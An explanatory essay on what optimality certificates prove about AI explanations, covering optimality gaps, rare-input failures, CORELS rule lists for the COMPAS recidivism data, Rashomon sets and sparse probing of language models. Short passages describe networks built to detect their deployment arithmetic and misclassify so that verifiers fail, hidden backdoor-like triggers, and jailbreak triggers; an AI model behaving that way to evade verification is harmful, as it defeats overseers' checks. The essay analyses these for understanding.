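# What an optimality certificate does and does not guarantee about an AI explanation

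## What an optimality certificate says, and what it leaves open

An optimality certificate is a proof that no candidate in a stated set scores better on a stated measure than the one chosen. The idea comes from mathematical optimisation, where a solver that plans delivery routes or picks variables for a regression can return both an answer and a bound that no other answer could beat. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have also used certificates in interpretable machine learning, the study of how to make learned models' decisions understandable to people. There, the candidates are explanations, such as short lists of if-then rules or small sets of input features. A certificate rules out the possibility that the search missed a better-scoring explanation in the stated set.

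The most widely used AI models are neural networks with billions of trained numerical parameters that nobody can read directly, so developers, auditors and regulators work from simpler descriptions. When a description comes with a proof, readers may think it proves more than it does, and take "provably optimal explanation" to mean that somebody understands the model, or even that the model is safe.

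### The certificate and the gap

The explained model f maps inputs to outputs. The explanation class G is the set of candidate explanations, and the objective L assigns each candidate a number, where lower is better. L is usually a measure of error plus a penalty for size. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) uses the fraction of training examples that a rule list gets wrong, plus a constant λ for each rule. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule raises L unless it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. The labels in that paper are recorded outcomes, such as whether a defendant reoffended, so the rule list is itself the predictor. To explain some other model f, one replaces the labels with f's outputs.

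A certificate for a candidate g* is a proof that

L(g*) ≤ L(g) for every g in G.

When G is small, a computer can score every member, and the certificate is the finished table. For realistic classes the table would be far too long, so the solver instead proves a lower bound B, a number that no candidate's score can fall below. One way to get B is to loosen the problem. *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens* (Bertsimas, King and Mazumder, 2015) looks for the best linear regression that uses at most k of p variables. The limit of k variables makes the problem hard. If it is dropped and only limits on the size of the coefficients remain, standard methods can solve the problem exactly. The loosened problem admits every original candidate and others, so its minimum cannot be higher than the original minimum. Solvers then tighten the bound by branch and bound, a search that splits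 G into parts and discards any part whose bound is already worse than the score of the best candidate found.

The true optimum lies between B and L(g*), so no candidate can beat g* by more than the difference L(g*) − B, called the optimality gap. If the gap is zero, g* is certified optimal. A positive gap is often good enough, so "proved optimal" in practice often means "proved optimal to within a tolerance". In *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Additive Models with Optimization and Statistical Guarantees* (2025), the search stops once the two bounds lie within a tolerance that the user picks. Commercial solvers do much the same by default. Gurobi's *What is the MIPGap* gives the gap as a fraction of the best value found and recommends a small nonzero tolerance, partly because computers work with finite precision.

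Proving that a candidate is the best can take much longer than finding it. On a diabetes data set with 350 observations and 64 variables, Bertsimas and colleagues' solver found the best six-variable and seven-variable models within seconds but needed another 10 to 20 minutes to certify them. For most of the run, the gap was therefore positive even though the solver had already found the best model. The gap also bounds only the score, and two rule lists with almost equal scores may have no rule in common.

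### Five statements

At least five different claims can stand behind the words "we have proved this explanation".

1. Best in class: no candidate in G has a lower objective than g*.
2. Close to f on the data: g* and f agree on nearly all the inputs that somebody collected.
3. Close to f over a domain: g* and f agree on all or nearly all of a stated set or distribution of inputs, including inputs that nobody tried.
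4. True of the system as deployed: what g* states about f also holds of the program that runs on actual hardware.
5. Acceptable: the behaviour that g* describes is behaviour people want.

Each of these can hold while the next one fails.

### Best in class, and nowhere near the model

Let f take three binary inputs and return x1 XOR x2, which is 1 when exactly one of x1 and x2 is 1. The third input, x3, does not affect the output. Let G contain eight candidates: the constants 0 and 1, the three variables, and their negations. Let L be the fraction of the eight possible inputs on which a candidate disagrees with f.

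The constant 0 is right on the four inputs where x1 equals x2. The candidate "x1" is right on the four inputs where x2 = 0, and "x2" does equally well by symmetry. Since f does not depend on x3, the candidate "x3" also matches it on half the inputs. The constant 1 and the negations are right wherever their opposites are wrong, so they too are right on four of the eight inputs. Every candidate therefore has L = 1/2, the lower bound is 1/2, and the gap is zero. The certificate is valid, but the explanation is no more accurate than a coin toss. Both "x1" and "NOT x1" can be certified as optimal, even though they contradict each other on every input.

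The problem is the choice of G. A two-rule list (if x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, return 1; else if x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, return 1; else return 0) matches f everywhere, but it is not in G, and the certificate covers only the candidates in G. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) make the general point in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* that simple stand-ins, however carefully chosen, often cannot approximate neural networks and other complex models well.

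An easy remedy is to print the value L(g*) next to the certificate. If a proved optimum has an error of one half, the reader then knows that no explanation of this kind is accurate enough. Angelino and colleagues value their certificates partly because a user can learn for certain whether a given class contains a sufficiently accurate transparent model before turning to an opaque one.

### Close on the data, wrong on a rare input

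Now let f take 20 binary inputs. It returns x1, except when x2 to x20 are all 1, in which case it returns the opposite of x1. Only two of the 1,048,576 possible inputs meet that condition, so the explanation "x1" is wrong on 1 input in 524,288. If somebody tests the explanation on 10,000 inputs drawn uniformly at random, the probability of seeing perfect agreement is (1 − 1/524,288)^10,000, or about 98%.

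More data and a richer class need not help. Three rules and a default describe f exactly: if x1 to x20 are all 1, return 0; else if x2 to x20 are all 1, return 1; else if x1 = 1, return 1; else return 0. The objective of Angelino and colleagues adds a penalty of λ per rule to the error rate, and lower is better. With λ = 0.01 and all 1,048,576 inputs as data, the exact list scores 0.03. The one-rule list "if x1 = 1, return 1; else return 0" scores 0.01 plus an error of about 0.000002. The certified optimum therefore leaves out the flip that occurs when x2 to x20 are all 1, even though the exact description was available and the data contained every case. Angelino and colleagues prove that each rule in an optimal list must apply to at least a fraction λ of the data, so at λ = 0.01 an optimal list cannot have a separate rule for behaviour confined to fewer than 1% of the examples.

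If the true error rate is p, the probability that n independent draws contain no errors is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p that means p ≈ 3/n. This is the basis of the rule of three, by which one can say with 95% confidence, after n trials without a failure, that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Medical researchers use it when a drug trial turns up no cases of a feared side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30, and warns that zero observed events do not show that a treatment is harmless; a reader should also ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

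For the 20-input example, 10,000 clean samples bound the error rate at 3 in 10,000, which is correct but about 157 times the real rate. Lowering the bound to 1 in 524,288 would take roughly 1.57 million clean samples, so checking every possible input would take fewer evaluations. Checking every input isn't feasible for a language model. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) lists combinations of model and question template with no failure in a budget of 100,000 evaluations, including five templates for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. If the evaluations were independent draws, the rule of three puts those failure rates below about 3 in 100,000. Showing "five nines", or 99.999% reliability, would take some 300,000 clean trials, because it allows only 1 failure in 100,000. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a direct count of 8 failures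 in 100,000 sampled outputs at one stage of fine-tuning. A batch of 512 outputs would miss a failure that rare about 96% of the time.

The rule of three holds only if the test inputs played no part in choosing the explanation, and its bound applies only to the distribution they were drawn from. If f's inputs start coming from a source that sets x2 through x20 all to 1 half the time, "x1" is wrong half the time, even though every calculation above is still correct. The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for patients of a given age or sex, but n must then be the number of test inputs in the subgroup. A test of 10,000 uniform draws usually includes no inputs that trigger the flip, so the rule gives no bound for those inputs.

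*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gives two reasons why tests before release miss failures after it: users' queries may follow a different distribution, and there are often orders of magnitude more of them. The larger number is enough on its own, since a million uniformly random queries would have an 85% chance of hitting the flip at least once. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) lists jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards, among the causes of a change in distribution. An attacker who knows the trigger can send it directly, however rare it is among ordinary queries.

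Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found the same failure in networks that nobody had rigged, which answers a possible objection that the 20-input function is rigged. They trained small transformers, the architecture behind language models, to predict closing brackets in strings with 20 bracket types nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the attention mechanism, which sets how much each earlier position contributes to a prediction. To do this, they projected the vectors it compares onto a few dimensions chosen by singular value decomposition. By a textbook theorem, this method gives the smallest squared error on the sampled vectors of any linear projection onto the same number of dimensions.

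Reduced to four dimensions, the simplified network matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time on new strings whose bracket patterns had appeared in training. On unfamiliar patterns, the original stayed almost perfectly accurate but the simplified version deviated considerably, so someone relying on it would have underrated the network. A different simplification, which put all the attention on the highest-scoring position, slightly outperformed the original on more deeply nested strings and would have led them to overrate it.

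According to *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), interpretability work rarely tests an explanation by using it to predict outputs on unseen inputs. In the paper's bracket experiments, some networks learned a faulty shortcut that showed only outside the training distribution. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, calls for tests under controlled shifts that preserve the supposed mechanism and break the rival shortcuts. Such tests are reasonable to ask for, but they would still cover only a sample of the domain.

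"Close" also has two meanings here. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where their intermediate steps also match. For example, one circuit can compute XOR by adding two bits and taking the remainder after division by two, while another combines AND, OR and NOT gates. The two circuits give the same output for every input, so an objective that compares only outputs cannot distinguish them, even though a description of how one works would be false of the other.

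### True of the function, false of the machine

Even perfect agreement over a whole domain concerns only f, a mathematical function with real-number parameters, while a computer runs an approximation of f. Floating-point arithmetic rounds intermediate results, so the order of operations can change the final result. In double precision, rounding downwards, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their classifications in a chosen environment. Network verifiers are programs that prove properties of a network over whole sets of inputs, and every one they tested failed to bound the behaviour of these networks once deployed.

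The attack shows that an explanation can match f on every input and still be wrong about the running system. It requires someone who knows the deployment environment and can tamper with the network, so it does not mean that ordinary rounding will invalidate an ordinary proof.

Software engineers have dealt with this problem for longer. The operating-system kernel seL4 has a machine-checked proof of correctness, and seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what that proof takes for granted: that about 340 lines of assembly code for ARM processors and some 1,200 lines of boot code are correct, that the hardware works as its formal model predicts, and that no misbehaving device has direct access to memory. The confidentiality proof does not cover leaks through timing. The assumptions need checking by other means, but with a published list, readers at least know what to check.

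### Proved, and still not what anyone wanted

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large contingent of Soviet missiles because its radar signals were reflecting off the moon. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) argues that a proof that the program was correct would not have prevented the alarm. Such a proof shows that a program satisfies its specification, the formal statement of what it should do. The specification would not have mentioned the moon, because nobody had thought of it.

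Smith's smaller example is a program that takes a number C and returns A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, a program proven correct may return 1 and 14. If the specification is changed to rule out 1, the program may return −1 and −14. Smith proposes calling such correctness proofs "relative consistency" because they show that two formal descriptions agree, but not that either one captures what people meant.

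The same is true of an explanation. The flip in the 20-input function could be a safety interlock or a backdoor, and the formula would be identical in either case. Angelino and colleagues write that their own certified rule lists for predicting rearrest cannot be used for policy-making, because the lists are not causal models and do not account for the costs of true and false positives.

### Proofs about the explanation and proofs about the model

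An optimality certificate establishes that L(g*) ≤ L(g) for every explanation g in G, whereas a behavioural guarantee establishes that f(x) has some property for every input x in a domain D. Replacing f with any other function that gives the same outputs on the collected data may invalidate a behavioural guarantee, but the optimality certificate remains valid because the objective depends on f only through those outputs.

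Guarantees about f also differ in strength. A deterministic guarantee allows no exceptions in its domain, while a probabilistic one allows a stated share of them. Blanc and colleagues work with both, and use "certificate" in the complexity-theory sense of a set of input features that determines f's output on a given input. If those features are held fixed and all the others are drawn uniformly at random, the output should change with probability at most ε. The guarantee is deterministic when ε is zero, but checking that can take exponentially many queries without knowledge of f's structure.

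In the 20-input example, all but two inputs have at least one 0 among x2 to x20. For any of these, fixing x1 alone leaves an error probability of 1 in 524,288, and also fixing one of the zeros reduces it to zero because the flip can no longer happen. For the two inputs that trigger the flip, every set of fewer than 20 features leaves an error probability of at least one half. Blanc and colleagues' algorithm is guaranteed to find a good feature set for a random input with probability 1 − δ, where the user chooses δ. If δ is above 1 in 524,288, the algorithm can fail on exactly those two inputs and still meet this guarantee.

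## Certified rule lists and decision trees for predicting rearrest

When deciding on bail or parole, some American judges see a computer-generated estimate of how likely the defendant is to reoffend. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a proprietary tool that produces such estimates, made by Northpointe, now called Equivant. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica argued that its scores were racially biased, but nobody outside the company could see how the tool calculated them. Angelino and colleagues asked whether courts needed a secret formula, and wrote CORELS (Certifiably Optimal RulE ListS), a program that finds the best rule list and certifies that it is optimal.

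### How the search closes the gap

A rule list is a chain of if-then statements that ends in a default prediction. Each person gets the prediction of the first rule whose condition they meet. Each rule predicts whichever outcome is more common among the people it captures, so the search only has to choose the conditions and their order. It minimizes the objective described earlier, training error plus λ per rule.

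CORELS relies on a simple fact about unfinished lists. People whom the first K rules capture never reach a later rule, so the mistakes made on them remain however the list continues. If those K rules misclassify a fraction ℓ of the data, every list that begins with them scores at least

b = ℓ + λK.

Extending the list adds at least one more penalty of λ, so any extension scores at least b + λ. If b + λ is no better than the best score so far, CORELS discards the whole branch.

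In a small run with invented numbers, 39 of 100 people reoffend. The available conditions are "priors" (more than three earlier offences), "young" (aged 18 to 20) and "male". Ten people meet both "priors" and "young", and 9 of them reoffend. Another 20 meet only "priors" (15 reoffend), 15 meet only "young" (11 reoffend), and 55 meet neither (4 reoffend). With λ = 0.05, each rule adds as much to the score as five mistakes. The table gives scores in hundredths, and its last column is b + λ.

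| Conditions, in order | Mistakes by the rules | Mistakes by the default | Score | Least possible score of a longer list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 39 | 39 | 5 |
| priors | 6 | 15 | 26 | 16 |
| young | 5 | 19 | 29 | 15 |
| male | 28 | 11 | 44 | 38 |
| young, priors | 10 | 4 | 24 | 25 |
| young, male | 22 | 2 | 34 | 37 |
| priors, young | 10 | 4 | 24 | 25 |
| priors, male | 16 | 5 | 31 | 31 |

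The search starts from the empty list, which has a score of 39 and a lower bound of 5, so the gap is 34. Scoring the one-rule lists lowers the best score to 26. Every longer list that begins with "male" scores at least 38, so the search discards that branch. The lowest bound among the remaining branches is 15, which leaves a gap of 11.

The search next extends "young", the branch with the lowest bound, and finds "young, priors", which scores 24. Adding a third rule to that list can't lower its score, because the rule would add five points and the default makes only four mistakes. The search also discards "young, male". That leaves "priors", where a longer list could score as low as 16, so the gap is 8. Extending "priors" produces one list that ties at 24 and another that scores 31. No remaining list can score below 24, so the gap is now zero. The search has proved that none of the 16 possible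 lists scores below 24, after scoring only 8 of them.

CORELS also uses some shortcuts that the toy run didn't need. It keeps only the better of two orderings of the same conditions. If two people have identical features but different outcomes, every rule list misclassifies one of them, so the search can add these unavoidable mistakes to its lower bound. On the Florida data discussed below, CORELS finished in about a minute on average. Without the bound for people with identical features, the runs hit their memory limit after more than two hours, before finishing.

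In a typical run on those data, CORELS evaluated 28 million unfinished lists. Trying every list of up to five rules would have taken 25 billion evaluations, and Angelino and colleagues estimate that trying every list of up to ten would take 21 million years. CORELS usually found the optimal list within about a second and spent the rest of the run proving that it was optimal. Proofs take much longer as λ falls. On a set of New York stop-and-frisk records, where the task was to predict whether police would find a weapon, a full run took 0.6 seconds at λ = 0.04, 70 seconds at 0.01 and about 27 minutes at 0.0025.

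### The Broward County result

ProPublica's data cover 7,214 people in Broward County, Florida, who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 or 2014. Angelino and colleagues used the 6,907 records with no missing values. The outcome to predict was a new criminal charge within two years, which happened to 46% of these people. At λ = 0.005, a typical certified list is:

- if aged 18–20 and male, predict yes;
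- else if aged 21–22 with two or three prior offences, predict yes;
- else if more than three prior offences, predict yes;
- else predict no.

To test such lists, the team divided the records into ten parts and used each part in turn as the test set, training on the other nine. Mean test accuracy was 66.5% (standard deviation 1.8 percentage points). COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10. When scores of 5 and above were counted as predicting rearrest, it was right 66.0% of the time (standard deviation 1.9 points). Logistic regression, random forests and several other standard methods did about as well, and accuracy varied far more between test sets than between methods. Predicting that nobody would be rearrested would have been right about 54% of the time, so none of these methods predicts rearrest well.

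The certificate covers the score on the training records (error plus penalty), not any of those accuracy figures. The test accuracies are ordinary measurements, although mean training accuracy exceeded mean test accuracy by no more than about one point for every method in the comparison.

Each proof also holds for only one training set. Any two of the ten training sets share eight-ninths of their records, yet the ten runs produced six different optimal lists. Most differ only in the order of the rules, but three of the ten runs added a fourth rule, for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offences. Changing λ has a larger effect. At λ = 0.02, all ten runs returned a single rule, which predicts "yes" for anyone with more than three prior offences. At λ = 0.005, each rule adds the same penalty as 31 mistakes among the roughly 6,200 training records, and at λ = 0.02 the same as 124.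 Whoever sets λ must judge how many extra mistakes to accept for a shorter list, because the optimisation does not determine this.

### Choices that come before the search

CORELS built its rule list from about 122 predefined conditions, each using one feature or a pair of features. The researchers had replaced ProPublica's three age bands with five, which were narrower for young people, and had left out the current charge because the records of it were unreliable. The search therefore excluded any list with a three-feature condition or an age cutoff at 24.

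The team removed conditions that apply to fewer than 0.5% of people. This cannot have excluded the optimum, because at λ = 0.005 no optimal list has a rule that covers so few. Work on decision trees shows that other preparation steps that seem equally safe do exclude the optimum.

In a tree, unlike a list, both answers to a question can lead to further questions. *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Hu, Rudin and Seltzer, 2019) adapts CORELS to trees in a method called OSDT. The penalty λ now applies to each leaf, an end point where the tree makes a prediction. The lower bound for a partly grown tree is the error in the leaves that the search will not split further, plus λ times the number of leaves. Trees are much harder to search. With ten yes-or-no features and a depth of up to four, Hu and colleagues count about 8 million rule lists and 9 × 10^20 trees. Their certified tree for the Broward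 data, at λ = 0.005, has an accuracy of 66.9%, so using the far larger class improved accuracy very little here.

The same paper has an example of how much the class matters. BinOCT, an earlier method, looks for the best tree among those completely filled out to a chosen depth. Only one of the 429 possible shapes for a tree with eight leaves is complete. On a standard test problem called Monk1, BinOCT's tree was 91% accurate and included two useless splits, while OSDT found a lopsided tree that was 100% accurate.

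Numerical features such as age or income are harder to handle because every gap between two recorded values is a possible place to split. Some tree methods reduce the number of possible splits with a step that Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020) call bucketization in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*. It sorts the data by one feature and forbids any split between two neighbours with the same outcome. Moving a split to the edge of a run of identical outcomes never adds a mistake when there is only one feature, but it can when there are two. A split in the middle of the run divides those people into two groups that the tree can then treat differently using the second feature, whereas a split at the edge keeps them together.

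Lin and colleagues construct a two-feature data set to prove that bucketization can lower the accuracy of the best tree. The best tree on the original data is 93.5% accurate, and the best tree after bucketization is 92.2% accurate. BinOCT, another optimal-tree method called DL8.5, and the team's own program, GOSDT, all produced these two figures. All of the optimality proofs are correct, but the proofs for 92.2% cover only the trees that are still possible after bucketization, which do not include the best tree on the original data. A reader told only that a tree is "provably optimal" cannot know that bucketization reduced the accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Lin and colleagues expect the loss to grow with more features. GOSDT avoids it by allowing a split between every pair of neighbouring values, and if a user stops the program early, it reports the remaining optimality gap.

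People still take shortcuts to find trees faster. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reported that optimal-tree methods could handle thousands of records and tens of yes-or-no features in about ten minutes. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) speeds up GOSDT with guesses taken from a larger, less readable model, such as which split points are worth considering. This is sensible for somebody who wants a good tree quickly, but any optimality claim is then relative to the guesses.

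### How many trees are nearly as good

A certificate does not establish how many other models score close to the optimum. The statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many such models the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set of a problem contains every model whose score is at most (1 + ε) times the optimum, for a margin ε that the user picks.

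*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presented the first complete enumeration of near-optimal sparse decision trees. Its program, TreeFARMS, reuses GOSDT's search but discards a branch only when its lower bound exceeds (1 + ε) times the optimum, whereas GOSDT discards any branch whose bound exceeds the best score so far. On the COMPAS data, with λ = 0.005 and a margin of 15% (ε = 0.15), the near-optimal set contains about 10^12 trees.

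Hu and colleagues' tree misclassifies 33.1% of people, and its objective adds a penalty of 0.005 per leaf, so the optimal score is probably around 0.35. A 15% margin admits trees that score about 0.05 worse, and few people would call those equally good. But the sets are large at tighter margins too. On a small test problem called Monk2, Xin and colleagues found about 10^8 trees within a 10% margin in 46 seconds. In the same time, a method that samples trees at random from a statistical model found 488 distinct trees, most of them outside the set. Anyone who judged the variety of good trees from such samples would have badly underestimated it.

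The optimal tree can also change when the data change slightly. Xin and colleagues prove that if a fraction r of the records is deleted, the new optimal tree still scores within a margin of 2r/L* on the full data, where L* is the old optimum. Deleting 1% of the records when L* is 0.35 gives a margin of 5.7%. The new optimal tree was therefore already a good tree on the full data, but it may use different splits. Changing the objective can also change which tree is optimal. In one of their examples, the most accurate tree, after the penalty, was a single leaf that gave everyone the same prediction, while the best tree for balanced accuracy, which weights the two outcomes equally, had six leaves.

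A certified tree that splits on age does not establish that age drives reoffending in Broward County, because another tree with nearly the same score may not use age at all. Xin and colleagues therefore compute the lowest and highest importance each feature has across all the near-optimal trees. On the COMPAS data, features based on prior offences are very important to some of these trees. On a survey about who would accept a coupon for a bar, two features that record how often a person goes to bars matter most in every near-optimal tree. A claim that holds for all the near-optimal trees is much better supported than one based on the optimal tree alone, but proving it requires enumerating them all. The same problem arises with neural networks, where several circuits can fit one network equally well.

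Later work has made these sets easier to compute. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) introduces a program that lists trees from best to worst, so a user who stops early still has the best ones. It runs up to a hundred times faster than TreeFARMS. Arslan and colleagues note that ten features and a depth of four can already give more than 10^12 trees. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRAXIS, a method that saves far more time and memory by approximating the set. PRAXIS regularly recovers almost the whole set, but it doesn't prove that no good tree is missing, and a claim about all good trees depends on that proof.

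Data preparation also narrows these sets of good trees. Most earlier programs accept only yes-or-no features, so users first cut each numerical feature at a few points, sometimes only three. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *ArborEnum*, enumerate the set over all the cut points and find that using only a few can miss many good trees and even important features. A feature may therefore look irrelevant to every good tree only because users cut it in the wrong places.

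### Using the certified model itself

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and a co-author of CORELS, OSDT and GOSDT, argues that institutions should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use readable ones instead. Hu and colleagues present OSDT as a way to make that possible. If a court uses the rule list itself, the explanation and the model are the same thing, so they cannot disagree even on rare inputs. An exception like the flip in the 20-input example would have to appear in the list for everyone to read.

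The reply succeeds completely on faithfulness. It also makes Rashomon sets much less of a problem, because the tree the court uses is the true account of how the court's predictions are made, even if a million other trees might have scored as well. A question of justice remains, since two trees with nearly equal scores can disagree about a particular defendant, who may reasonably ask why the court chose this one.

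The certificate plays a smaller part in the reply than one might expect. A mediocre rule list built by a quick heuristic would be just as transparent if a court used it. The proof matters most when the best list is not good enough, because a buyer then knows there is no better one to find. In Broward County the certified list, three rules about age, sex and prior offences, did as well as COMPAS, which needs answers to more than 130 questions. Angelino and colleagues therefore write that it is "not clear what value COMPAS scores possess".

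People can misapply rules even when the rules are printed in full. The Arnold Foundation's public-safety assessment is a fully transparent score with only nine factors. Angelino and colleagues report that people have miscalculated it in serious criminal trials, which led to a lawsuit. A three-rule list leaves less room for error, but someone could still miscount the prior offences.

Transparency also does not make the predictions fair. Among people in the Broward data who do not reoffend, the certified lists flag Black people much more often than white people. COMPAS shows the same pattern, which was central to ProPublica's complaint. Angelino and colleagues say they don't know whether their lists are fair, but argue that a readable model at least makes fairness easier to debate. *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) builds fairness requirements into a CORELS search. Someone still has to choose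 the definition of fairness, and the resulting list is optimal only among those that satisfy it.

The reply also applies only to problems that small models can handle. Angelino and colleagues state that CORELS is not meant for raw images or other data whose individual features mean nothing to a person. Three rules can replace a recidivism score because the data support only weak predictions and a few features contain most of the predictive information. There's no reason to think a few rules could replace a system that writes software or answers questions in ordinary language. For such systems, Rudin's advice amounts to not using them where the stakes are high, and people who use them anyway still have to explain one model with another.

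### The same list as an account of COMPAS

The Broward rule list is about as accurate as COMPAS, but that doesn't show that COMPAS is doing something similar. The list misclassifies 33.5% of people and COMPAS misclassifies 34.0%. With those error rates, the two could agree on as few as 32.5% of cases, if they never misclassify the same person, or as many as 99.5%, if their errors overlap as much as possible.

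The error rates by race are somewhat better evidence. The certified lists use only age, sex and criminal history, yet their errors differ between Black and white people in much the same way as those of COMPAS. Angelino and colleagues suggest that the data could be responsible, because Black people in the records tend to be younger and have longer criminal histories, with an average of 4.4 crimes against 2.6 for white people. This shows that a tool could produce the pattern without using race, but not that COMPAS does so. The COMPAS questionnaire includes questions about how often a person has moved house in the past year and whether a parent has ever been to prison, and a list trained on arrest records contains no information about how much weight COMPAS gives the answers.

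Anyone who wants to explain COMPAS with a rule list has to train the list on COMPAS's scores instead of on later arrests, then test how closely it matches those scores on new cases. Even if the list matches closely, many others that rely on different features may match almost as well, so the person choosing the explanation can pick a flattering one. Aïvodji and colleagues use the term "fairwashing" for making an unfair model look fair with a misleading explanation.

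## Finding the best few neurons to read a concept from

A rule list trained on COMPAS's scores describes only the tool's inputs and outputs. Anyone with a copy of a neural network can also look at the numbers it computes between input and output. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes thousands of numbers for every token. Each number is the activation of one neuron. A probe is a simple classifier that uses these activations to predict a property of the text, such as whether it is in French. To train one, researchers run the model on labelled texts, record the activations and fit the classifier to the labels, without changing the model.

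A probe has to be simple for its success to be evidence that the model being studied represents a concept. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) point out in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that a probe as capable as GPT-3 could work out almost any property from the words alone, whether or not the model represents it. They used linear probes that each read at most k neurons.

### The k-sparse problem

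A linear probe gives neuron j a weight β_j, adds up the weighted activations and predicts "French" if the total is above a threshold. The k-sparse problem is to choose the weights that minimise

loss(β) + λ₂ × (sum of all β_j²), with at most k of the β_j different from zero.

The loss measures how badly the probe fits the labels, and the second term, called a ridge penalty, discourages large weights. The explanation class consists of all linear probes that use at most k neurons. For linear regression without the ridge penalty, statisticians call this problem best subset selection.

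Finding the weights for a given set of neurons is easy, but there are so many possible sets that choosing the best one is hard. The largest model in Gurnee and colleagues' study has 16,384 neurons per layer, which makes 134 million pairs and about 9.8 × 10^18 sets of five. Choosing the best set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

Most people use shortcuts, such as ranking the neurons by how much their average activation differs between French and other text and keeping the top k. Another shortcut is the lasso, which replaces the limit on the number of weights with a penalty on their total size. Shortcuts can give much worse results than an exact method. In *Mixed-Integer Optimization for Responsible Machine Learning*, Justin, Sun and colleagues (2025) fit a regression to crime data from 1,993 cities. All 100 features explained 84% of the variation. A lasso tuned to keep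 four features explained 25%, and an exact method's four features explained 81%.

### How a solver proves that no other set is better

Exact methods give each neuron an indicator z_j, which is 1 if the probe may use the neuron and 0 otherwise. The indicators must add up to at most k, and each weight must satisfy |β_j| ≤ M z_j, where M is a chosen limit on the size of a weight. The solver gets a lower bound by letting the indicators take fractional values.

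On its own, this bound is often weak. With M = 2 and k = 1, the loosened problem can give four neurons a weight of 0.5 each, because each needs an indicator of only 0.25 and the four indicators add up to 1. No one-neuron probe can do that, so the loosened minimum may be far below any score a real probe could reach. The perspective relaxation fixes much of this by replacing β_j² in the ridge penalty with β_j²/z_j. The penalty stays the same for a real probe, where each indicator is 0 or 1, so the bound is still valid. For the four-neuron mixture, the penalty rises from λ₂ to 4λ₂, which raises the bound.

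Branch and bound then takes one neuron at a time, sets its indicator to 0 in one branch and 1 in the other, and computes a new bound for each. Cutting-plane methods instead replace the objective with a set of tangent planes, which lie on or below it because it is convex (bowl-shaped), so the minimum over the planes is a lower bound. The solver adds a tangent plane at that minimum, which raises the bound, and repeats until the bound reaches the score of a real probe.

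Either search can wrongly discard a branch if it treats an approximate minimum as a lower bound. Suppose the loosened problem in some branch has a true minimum of 0.300, the solver stops early at 0.304, and the best probe so far scores 0.302. The search would discard the branch because 0.304 is above 0.302, even though the branch might contain a probe scoring 0.301. Liu, Shafiee and Lodi (2025), in *Scalable First-order Method for Certifying Optimal k-Sparse GLMs*, avoid this with duality. Every loosened problem has a companion maximisation problem, and any candidate answer to the companion has a value no higher than the loosened minimum, so stopping early can weaken the bound but not make it false.

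### Sparse probing in 2023

Gurnee and colleagues probed seven Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 properties. These included the language of a text, the programming language of a source file, parts of speech, and facts such as a person's occupation. They compared several ways of choosing up to eight neurons, including a cutting-plane method they call optimal sparse probing. The scores below are F1 scores on new text at the best layer, averaged over models and properties. F1 combines the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

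| How the neurons were chosen | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 8 | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.712 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Largest difference in average activation | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Largest weights in a lasso-type probe | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.890 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.891 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The exact method scored about one point higher than the simplest shortcut but took about 180 times as long. At k = 8, it scored slightly lower than the lasso-type ranking.

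That is consistent with the proofs, because they don't show that the chosen eight neurons are the best in the layer. To save time, the team first ranked the neurons by difference in average activation and ran the exact method on only the top 50. Fifty neurons form about 2.1 million sets of five, so in the largest model the exact method could choose from only one in every 4.6 trillion five-neuron sets.

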